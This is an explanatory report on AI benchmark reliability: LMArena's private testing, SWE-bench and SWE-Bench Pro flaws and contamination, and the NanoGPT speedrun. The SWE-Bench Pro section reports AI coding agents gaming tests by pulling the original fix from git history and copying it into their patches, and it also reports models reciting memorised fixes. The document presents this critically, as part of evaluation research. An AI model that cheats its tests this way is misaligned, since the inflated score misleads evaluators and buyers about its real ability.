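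Singh and colleagues also tried it on Arena itself. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it received scores of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the gap was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way and the margins overlapped. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. The experiment illustrates the problem, though two submissions are too few to show how big the advantage usually is.

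Small advantages matter more on a crowded leaderboard, just as Baidu's mattered on ImageNet. Arena reduces this effect by accounting for margins of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, so models with overlapping margins can share a rank.

Arena's best argument is that an advantage from luck doesn't last. New visitors keep voting after a model's release, and their votes played no part in the developer's choice of variant. Suppose the luckiest of 27 variants starts with a 13-point advantage from 3,000 votes. With old and new votes combined, that advantage would fall to about 6 points after another 3,000 votes, and to about 1 after 27,000 more. ImageNet records weren't corrected in this way because everyone kept using the same photographs.

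### When voters really do prefer the best variant

Variants are rarely equally good. Near the end of development, a company often has several candidates that it has trained slightly differently and that do well on different tasks. Two such candidates for Aya-Vision-32B, submitted by Singh and colleagues, scored 1,097 and 1,059. With these margins of error, chance would typically produce a gap of about 17 points between equally good models, so some of the 38-point difference is probably real.

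*Feedback on Figure 7* treats this kind of gain as a success, because a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's team said that if private testing helped developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, that was "a positive thing". Private tests also give a developer thousands of user reactions before launch, which are much closer to everyday use than the results of a multiple-choice exam. Private testing may well speed up product development, but nobody has measured by how much.

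The argument works if Arena's voters want what other users want. As in the receipt example, a rating combines general usefulness, any appeal specific to Arena's voters, and luck. Fresh votes from the same kind of people remove only the luck. If voters prefer a confident answer with headings and emoticons to a short correct one, they will still prefer it after the model's release, and the rating will stay high.

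Arena's visitors are also unusual in that they lean towards software developers, according to Singh and colleagues. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena limits questions to 12,000 characters, which rules out most long documents, so its votes are little help to a company that wants a model to check long contracts.

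### Training on Arena's conversations

Developers can also use Arena's conversations to make a model more appealing to the site's voters. A developer that connects its own model to the site sees every question visitors send to that model, so adding variants gives the developer more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much of Arena's data each group of models had received:

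| Models | Share of data (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4 |
| – OpenAI's | 20.4 |
| – Google's | 19.2 |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7 |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9 |

LMArena complained that the figure of about 9 per cent left out open-weight models such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9 per cent. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides' figures are close when they cover the same models.

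The data is useful partly because the same questions recur. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with a large sample of one month's questions has already seen some of those its models will be tested on the next month.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Each copy got the same amount of training, and only the share of data from Arena differed. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

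| Training data from Arena (per cent) | Win rate on ArenaHard (per cent) | MMLU score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent, while the MMLU score fell slightly. If Arena's voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, the improvement would have added about 200 rating points, far more than luck plausibly could.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena. ArenaHard uses fixed questions and a language model as judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models may not hold once a developer trains for the test, which is the problem Goodhart described. A language model may also score a familiar style higher than people would. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on questions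 like Arena's, but it doesn't show how far a company could raise its actual rating.

The flat MMLU score also doesn't prove that the gain was useless outside Arena. A little extra training on conversations probably wouldn't teach a model many new facts, but it might make its explanations clearer for everyone. To find out, the researchers would have needed human judges to rate answers to open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena.

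### What Arena changed

Two of the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended concern which models Arena keeps in its battles and how often it shows them. On a given day in early 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model might appear in up to 34 per cent of battles, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka. The researchers also found that Arena had almost completely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

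Retirement can distort a ranking because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian questions grew from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left the battles in 2023 misses the later questions that would have raised its score. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues showed that retiring one halfway through could change the order of all four. They did not show how often this had happened on Arena.

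Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of 30 April 2026, adopts some of the recommendations:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, with no limit except Arena's capacity. |
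| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | There are no quotas. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists or rivals are better and cheaper. |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. It adjusts the ratings to allow for this. |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Arena keeps a public list. |

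If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena now also marks the score as preliminary until enough new people have voted. This mostly keeps readers from being misled by a lucky score, as long as they notice the label.

Other rules address what Meta did. A developer can still get a score for a model shortly before releasing it, but must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model and must release it within two weeks. Otherwise, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Under these rules, Meta would have had to release its experimental version to keep second place.

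But a company may still test 27 variants, keep 26 scores secret and release the one that voters like best. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developer to help it improve its models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a later version of the policy, keeps both practices. Someone who sees a new model at the top of the leaderboard can now be fairly sure that it is the model on sale, but can't tell how many others its developer tried first.

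## SWE-bench: a coding test from launch to withdrawal

Arena's ranking depends on its visitors' preferences. Coding tests can avoid this problem, because a computer can run the code a model writes and check whether it works. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, tests models this way on real bugs. For much of the next two years, AI companies launching a major model usually quoted a score on it or on a cleaned-up version from OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI told everyone to stop quoting these scores and recommended a replacement test, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later.

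### From a bug report to a hidden test

Open-source projects on the website GitHub keep a public record of their work. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an *issue*. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a *pull request*, and often adds tests to show that the change works. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the change into the official code.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into tasks:

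1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python.
2. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the new tests on the code before and after the change, and kept the pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

That left 2,294 tasks. In each one, a model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the original patches changed an average of 33.

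The model never sees the tests that grade its patch. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The rest, typically about 50, already passed and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. In principle, its patch can be completely different from the original one. But the programmer who wrote the tests had already settled on a particular fix, and some tests check for details of that fix that aren't in the issue.

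The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks, or about 45 of them.

A small team could make progress on SWE-bench without training a model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on an easier 300-task subset ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on its *harness* (the software, tools and instructions around a model during a test). Tasks like these are also good training material, because a program can check thousands of attempts without human help. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that trained models on them. Such training is a plausible way for a benchmark to speed up real progress, though nobody has measured by how much. It can also raise a score faster than it raises general ability, because the model is practising the task it will be tested on.

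### The 500-task Verified set

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety assessments to judge how well its models could work without supervision, and found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user complains that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the patched code issues a warning with the exact wording the original programmers used. They had settled on that wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

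OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1 per cent of tasks because the tests might fail valid solutions, and 38.3 per cent because the issue was too vague. OpenAI dropped 68.3 per cent of the tasks in all and chose 500 of the rest for a new set, SWE-bench Verified.

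GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original test to 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on text from the web had probably seen the tasks.

Scores then rose quickly. The last one here, from Tech Jacks Solutions, is a measurement by the independent tester vals.ai:

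| Date | Test | System | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 2.0 |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | Best system | 20 |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2 |
| August 2025 | Verified | Best model | 74.9 |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best model | 80.9 |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 |

By early 2026, SWE-bench was "one of the benchmarks that the labs love to list" (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Customers also routinely used benchmark scores to choose models, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

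Most of these numbers came from the companies themselves. Digital Applied (2026) found that vendors had submitted 99 of the 100 scores on one Verified leaderboard that June. Companies also ran different subsets of the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their computers. This seems to have made little difference to the scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, which changes GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

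### The February 2026 audit

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks:

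| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of the original fix that the task doesn't mention | 35.5 |
| Wide tests, which check for extra features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8 |
| Other problems | 5.1 |

One of the wide tests comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three separate bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and still failed the tests.

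The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 per cent of all 500, and there may be others among the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was flawed, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

### The pylint example

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A programmer can write `a: str = None`, where the type hint `str` shows that the variable `a` should hold text. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints and asked for the diagram to show something like "a : String".

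The programmer who fixed this in pylint wrote a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The test file that came with the fix begins by importing that function by name. The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation` because the function didn't exist when the user reported the problem.

A model might fix the problem and produce correct diagrams, but name its helper function `read_type_hint` or not write one at all. When the grader opens the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error, so the model fails the task before the tests check any diagrams.

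The only reliable way for a model to know the name `get_annotation` is to have seen the original fix, which is possible because pylint's code is public. A lucky guess is also possible, since the name is fairly natural.

The effect on a leaderboard can be large. Take two imaginary models that are equally good programmers, each able to solve 90 per cent of the 418 tasks outside the flawed group. One has never seen the original fixes and fails all 82 flawed tasks. The other remembers enough to pass half of them:

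| | Has not seen the fixes | Remembers some |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks solved (of 418) | 376 | 376 |
| Flawed tasks solved (of 82) | 0 | 41 |
| Score (per cent) | 75.2 | 83.4 |

A developer that keeps the original fixes out of its training data would fall 8 points behind. This gap matters more as models improve, because a model can score at most 83.6 per cent without solving any of the 82 flawed tasks. The best score in February 2026 was already close to that limit, at 80.9 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95 per cent in June. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones.

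Fable 5 might have remembered the fixes or guessed well from the style of the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers might have been too harsh. There is some evidence for the last explanation. The research organisation METR asked maintainers to look at rejected patches for 27 of the tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. But OpenAI's reviewers asked a different question, whether a correct patch could fail, and many of the patches in METR's small sample may have been wrong.

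### What models remembered

OpenAI first noticed the leak in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1. If leaked knowledge explained all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to the model's score, as much as the best score on Verified had improved in the previous six months.

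OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to see how much of the benchmark they had memorised. It gave GPT-5 the task descriptions, fixes and tests, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models could recall some of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a line from the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

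This is convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI published only selected examples and did not say what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. The examples also can't show whether a company meant to train on the tasks, because any developer that trains on popular Python projects will include the fixes unless it removes them.

Contamination was not obvious at first. Jimenez and colleagues had compared older tasks with ones from 2023, which the models were less likely to have trained on, and found that most models did about equally well on both. But those models solved so few tasks of any age that contamination would have been hard to detect. Ganhotra cites an earlier warning, a 2024 study of two simpler coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, which found that models did much better on the problems most similar to their training data.

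### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng and colleagues designed it to avoid the known problems. They used larger tasks, whose original fixes averaged 107 lines across four files. To prevent failures like pylint's, they listed the function names that the tests needed.

They also divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

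| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks to check for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scale AI keeps the tasks but publishes scores |

The open-source projects all had *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer leaks in the public set than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But by April 2026 OpenAI had put a note beside GPT-5.5's score on the test warning of signs of memorisation, according to Ganhotra, and Anthropic added a similar note for Claude Opus 4.7.

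OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Much of that rise came from changes in how people ran the test. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the test's official page, lists GPT-5 at 23.3 per cent in its first results and 41.8 per cent in a later table. Some runs had a limit of 50 steps and a cap on cost, while others had up to 250 steps and no cap, which probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic reported the 80.3 per cent score for its own model, Claude Fable 5, using its own harness. Wombatech, which tracks the scores, put the best result on Scale AI's leaderboard that June at 59.1 per cent.

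| Model and set-up | Score (per cent) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Scale AI's first results | 23.3 | |
| GPT-5, Scale AI's later table | 41.8 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Scale AI's leaderboard | 59.1 | 17.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's harness | 80.3 | 21.2 |

The first of these rises involved no new model. The second is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, though GPT-5.4 also had a different harness. The third involved both a newer model and a harness that Anthropic chose, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed.

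### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI audited the public set in July. An automated check flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the set was broken and retracted its recommendation.

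Many of the flaws resembled those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Other flaws made scores too high. Some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an unfinished patch could pass, and the engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the public set. Models could also pass some of the other tasks the engineers marked as broken. If all these other tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75 per cent, but Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed dozens of them.

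### Fixes in the commit history

Some models had an easier way to find the answers. Programmers use a system called git, which records each change to a project as a *commit*. SWE-Bench Pro supplied each project with its full history, including commits made after the bug report, one of which was the original fix. A model could find that commit with a simple command and copy the fix into its own patch.

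Looking up a bug's solution in the project's history is gaming by the model, one of several ways AI agents cheat on their tests. Programmers normally read a project's history too, but they can't find the solution to a new bug there because nobody has written it yet. A score earned by looking up solutions therefore doesn't measure the ability to write them.

VentureBeat reported that the company Datacurve reviewed a sample of runs and concluded that two Claude Opus models had read the stored fix in more than 12 per cent of theirs. AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk gives these rates for attempts to recover fixes from the history: 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 18 per cent for Opus 4.7, about 1 per cent for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The talk did not give the exact number of runs or how many attempts succeeded. Datacurve has an interest in the findings because it makes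 a rival test called DeepSWE.

Others found the same loophole. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched the repository history or could fetch the fixed code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked the main GitHub addresses. Epoch AI had already removed the later history from its version of Verified, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a similar change that a model developer made to SWE-Bench Pro.

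If all the copied patches would otherwise have failed, copying in 12 per cent of runs could add as much as 12 points to a score. The CAIS results suggest a smaller effect on the scores that companies published:

| Model | Company's own figure (per cent) | CAIS (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 |

Anthropic may already have blocked the loophole in its own tests, or its models may have copied mainly fixes they could have written themselves. The comparison can't show whether either explanation is right, because CAIS also used a different harness for the Claude models.

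In mid-June the testing company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because models could copy the answers, and replaced it with DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch. The solutions to these tasks have never been part of the public projects, and the graders check what the software does without requiring a particular implementation.

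Replacing one test in the index changed the order of the leading coding agents. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73 and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 77. A buyer who had used the earlier ranking to choose between the top systems could easily have chosen the wrong one. By contrast, ImageNet's ranking had barely changed when researchers replaced its photographs.

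### How much of the rise was real

Scale AI's private codebases offer the best check on SWE-Bench Pro, because models are very unlikely to have trained on them. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 per cent on the public set and 17.8 per cent on the commercial set, which draws on those private codebases, a gap of 4.9 points. GPT-5's gap was 8.2 points. These gaps could come from contamination of the public set or from harder tasks in the commercial one.

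Later scores help to separate the two. If models were mainly learning the public answers, the gap between their public and private scores should have widened. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9 per cent on the public set and, according to Wombatech, 47.1 on the commercial one. The gap was still only 4.8 points, although both scores had more than doubled. This is good evidence that much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar code, though looser limits on steps and cost may have raised both scores. Chance could also move the commercial score by about 3 points either way. The comparison does not cover the rise from about 50 to 80 per cent, since Wombatech lists no higher score on the commercial set.

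Even when a model passes the tests without cheating, its patch may not be good enough to use. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

Maintainers can be strict, so METR also gave them 47 original human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent. METR treated 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model with a 34 per cent approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50.

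By that measure, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The study also ends with models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

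The approval rate also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when METR includes only the best model of each period. A score can miss real gains as well as exaggerate them. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main improvement was in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure.

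Which model ranks higher may depend on whether a test measures code quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives two scores for each model on another new test. GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8 per cent of the tasks and Fable 5 to 46.5 per cent. When the solutions also had to meet standards of taste and design, Fable 5 scored 29.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 15.9 per cent.

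The evidence supports a large, real improvement since 2023. Leaked fixes can't explain how models went from solving almost none of the tasks to solving nearly half of those in private codebases. The last 10 or 20 points on each test, which companies were competing over, are much less trustworthy.

### A competitor as judge

OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it was calling unreliable. When it published the July audit, Fable 5 had an advertised score of 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, far ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline of Sina's *双标?!* (2026), Chinese for "Double standard?!", reports that Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI on the test and quotes critics who accused the company of changing the exam because it couldn't bear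 to lose.

The main finding does not depend on OpenAI's word alone, although the timing was convenient. Artificial Analysis had dropped the test weeks earlier for a different reason, and Anthropic had itself reported signs of memorisation. OpenAI's February audit also included damaging evidence about its own GPT-5.2. The exact figure of 30 per cent is harder to trust. In 2024 OpenAI published its reviewers' judgements on every task they checked, but Ganhotra points out that it did not do this for either 2026 audit. Scale AI and other competitors therefore cannot check the individual judgements and dispute them.

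### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra's remedy is a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed;
- the unstated details that the tests require, such as pylint's function name;
- what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

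He wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1 per cent on a test called Expert-SWE but gave no information about the test's tasks and no scores for rival companies' models.

Benchmark papers could disclose more about their tests. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) graded well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests, including the harness, settings and cost. The four papers on older kinds of test averaged 0.66, and the eight on tests for AI agents averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running a model. Ghaderi graded the papers alone and warns that a well-described result can still be wrong.

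An audit trail would have helped with SWE-bench Verified, because a second score without the 82 flawed tasks would have shown how much they affected the results. A buyer still would not have known whether maintainers would accept the patches. An audit trail may also come too late, since the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had already reached 80 per cent when OpenAI published its audit.

Openness also conflicts with the other main defence against leaks, keeping the tasks secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60 per cent of its main index on tests with private questions or answers. They include FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a patch on whether a maintainer would merge it. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses a version of the same test in its coding index, which no longer includes DeepSWE. Publishing a full audit trail for a private test would reveal the hidden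 requirements and perhaps the answers. The organisers could let an outside auditor see the tasks instead, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. FrontierMath showed that it also matters who else has access.

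## The NanoGPT speedrun: a metric that is itself the goal

The NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Unlike with those private coding tests, the text, the target and the record-holders' code are all public.

### The target

The standard is a level of *loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The formula is the one Zhang and colleagues used to look for memorised arithmetic problems, with the sign reversed and an average over N *tokens* (words or pieces of words) instead of characters:

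loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Entrants must reach 3.28, which means giving the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 27.

The target loss comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His program took 45 minutes to reach that loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan turned this into a contest, with the rules and records on a public page called *Modded-NanoGPT*. Everyone uses eight H100s and the same stream of training text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss is averaged over the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation set, a separate part of FineWeb. Entrants may change almost anything else, including the design of the model.

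### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The table shows some of the main changes across nearly 100 records. Several involve *attention*, the part of the network that uses information from earlier text.

| Date | Main change | Record before | Record after | Time saved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better-tuned training and a new way to encode word order | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30 |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21 |
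| October 2024 | Several updates to the network's design | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32 |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 30 |
| September 2025 | Flash Attention 3 and related changes | 168.7 s | 163.9 s | 3 |
| May 2026 | A small correction to attention | 81.8 s | 81.2 s | 0.7 |
| 2026 | A bundle including a table of short token sequences and faster, less precise arithmetic | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41 |
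| October 2026 | Hints from 37 billion tokens of text | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83 |

An *optimiser* is the rule for adjusting the model's numbers after each batch of text. For each layer, it starts from a matrix of proposed changes, G, which mathematicians can split into three parts, G = USVᵀ. U and V hold the directions of change and S holds the size of the change in each direction. Muon makes all the sizes roughly equal, so that a few large ones don't drown out the rest. Splitting the matrix exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales it down and applies a short formula five times, which changes each size s like this:

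s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A size of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan and his collaborators estimate that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token, and that Muon adds less than 2 per cent to the running time.

Muon was unusual among the early records because it was a new idea. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. METR (2026) classified these records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0 and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. FlexAttention, for example, saved 30 per cent mainly because an entrant switched to a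 newly released library. Invented ideas became more common later and accounted for a third of the records after the first 20.

Herman Brunborg set the latest time. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method, which uses the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table lists the tokens that most often follow each short sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This made training six times faster, a bigger proportional gain than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

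### Building on open code

An entrant starts from the current record's code, changes something and publishes the result. In December 2024 Braden Koszarsky cut the record from 4.66 to 4.41 minutes by feeding extra information about each token, called *value embeddings*, into the attention layers. Four days later two other entrants reached 3.95 minutes by rearranging the value embeddings and making other improvements to the code. One of them, You Jiacheng, refined the idea twice more and on 17 December brought the time down to 3.57 minutes, 23 per cent less than before Koszarsky's change 13 days earlier.

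An improvement can lose value while its inventor is still writing it up. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making the code use memory more efficiently. By the time this change entered the official history, others had reached 92.1 seconds, and the change saved only 0.4 seconds.

METR found four records, including Aster's, that credit an AI system alongside a person. It judged none of them to be deep, but four is too few to compare with human work, and nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts came before them. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unsupervised runs by 18 AI models on a related contest for optimisers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record. In similar experiments, Prime Intellect found that AI agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed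 new human records to keep improving. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns the record history into a test by pairing each early record with the next one as the target to reproduce.

The reward for a record is mostly attention. Jordan promises to repost new records so that their authors can "vacuum up all the clout". Entrants have to share their method with their rivals to get that credit.

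### Why the time is hard to fake

A model can raise its score on a question set by memorising the answers, which doesn't help the user. In the speedrun, the easiest way to improve a score is usually to find a faster way to train, which is what entrants want anyway. An entrant could still cheat by training on the validation text, which is public, but the rules forbid changing the data and this would be visible in the code. Anyone with eight suitable chips can also rerun an entry in minutes.

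Some work is not timed, though, and early entrants could benefit from that. One software setting took about 25 minutes of untimed preparation and saved about 3 seconds of timed training. The first ten training steps were also untimed. Jordan closed both loopholes after the 21st record, and the same code then took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933.

The ban on changing the data can exclude real improvements too. In January 2025 an entrant reached 2.77 minutes by splitting text into tokens more efficiently, which allowed a much smaller model vocabulary. Jordan called the run "very interesting" but did not count it, because every record has to predict the same tokens.

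### Lucky runs

Training begins from random numbers, so the same program reaches a slightly different loss each time. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by a Yale student who set the May 2026 record with two classmates, puts the typical variation at 0.0014. A program with a true average of 3.281 would get below the 3.28 target in about one run in four. An entrant who published only that run would appear to have met the target.

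To prevent this, entrants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss is at most 3.28, with p < 0.01. If the true average were exactly 3.28, results good enough to pass would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

The Yale record shows how the rule works. The previous program trained for 1,440 steps. Cutting 30 of them saved 1.64 seconds but raised the average loss to 3.283, which was too high. The students then adjusted the attention layers to remove information that the network already had. This lowered the loss enough to allow the shorter schedule, although the extra calculation used up much of the time saved. Over ten runs the loss averaged 3.27865, with a standard deviation of 0.00105:

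t = (3.28 − 3.27865) / (0.00105 / √10) ≈ 4.1

That corresponds to p ≈ 0.0014, so the entry passed. It saved about half a second net. The students also ran the previous record ten times on the same machine. Its average of 3.27941 met the target, but those ten runs alone would not have passed the significance test.

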